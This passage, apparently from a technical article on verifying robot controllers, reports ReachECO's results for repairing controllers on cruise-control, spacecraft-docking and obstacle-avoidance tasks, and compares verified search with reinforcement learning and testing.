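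ReachECO also records regions from which it has proved that no available action avoids a later failure, so it doesn't search them again. On the cruise-control task with a smaller starting region, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds.

| Task | Controllers repaired or verified | Cells changed | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 12.6% on average | 19 seconds on average |
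| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | from none to 3,309, less than 0.001% of all cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car with two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

No tool in the verification competition has handled the full version of the docking benchmark. Kresse and colleagues verified an even larger starting region, over more than 850 steps. But their fixed-action controllers are much easier to analyse than the competition's network, so the result is stronger evidence for designing controllers to be easy to verify than for progress in verifying ordinary networks.

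Before the repair, the car completed 1,000 test runs without a collision, which gives 95% confidence in a success rate above 99.7%. Yet the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The test runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO then changed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells contained rare failures or whether the computed sets were too large, so the case doesn't prove that testing missed a real danger. The repair removed the doubt with a small change.

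ReachECO handles safety and reach-avoid tasks, not whole LTL formulas. Since every automaton transition is a reach-avoid task, a designer could in principle apply ReachECO to each transition in a verified search, if the controllers are of the right type. After a repair, the designer would have to recheck only the transitions whose reachable sets overlap the changed cells. The main obstacle is again size, because the reachable sets and the search for safe continuations both grow quickly with longer horizons and more state variables.

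### When to use which

Verified search suits a robot with up to about six state variables, a mission that ends, a small set of starting states and a measured disturbance bound. It is most attractive when a collision would be much worse than not starting the mission, and when missions change often but the regions stay the same, because the designer can then reuse the controllers.

Reinforcement learning with test runs is the better choice when the system has dozens of state variables or the designer has no trustworthy bound on the disturbance. It also suits patrols with random disturbances, for which useful proofs are rare. The designer should be able to tolerate occasional failures and run many tests under realistic conditions.

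One mission can call for both verified search and reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot drives to a shelf and then picks up a box with its arm. The drive has three state variables, so the designer can prove that it ends in a known set of states without a collision. The arm has 25, so the designer trains a policy for it and tests it. The tests should start from states throughout the known set, including its edges, because the arm may have to work from any of them.
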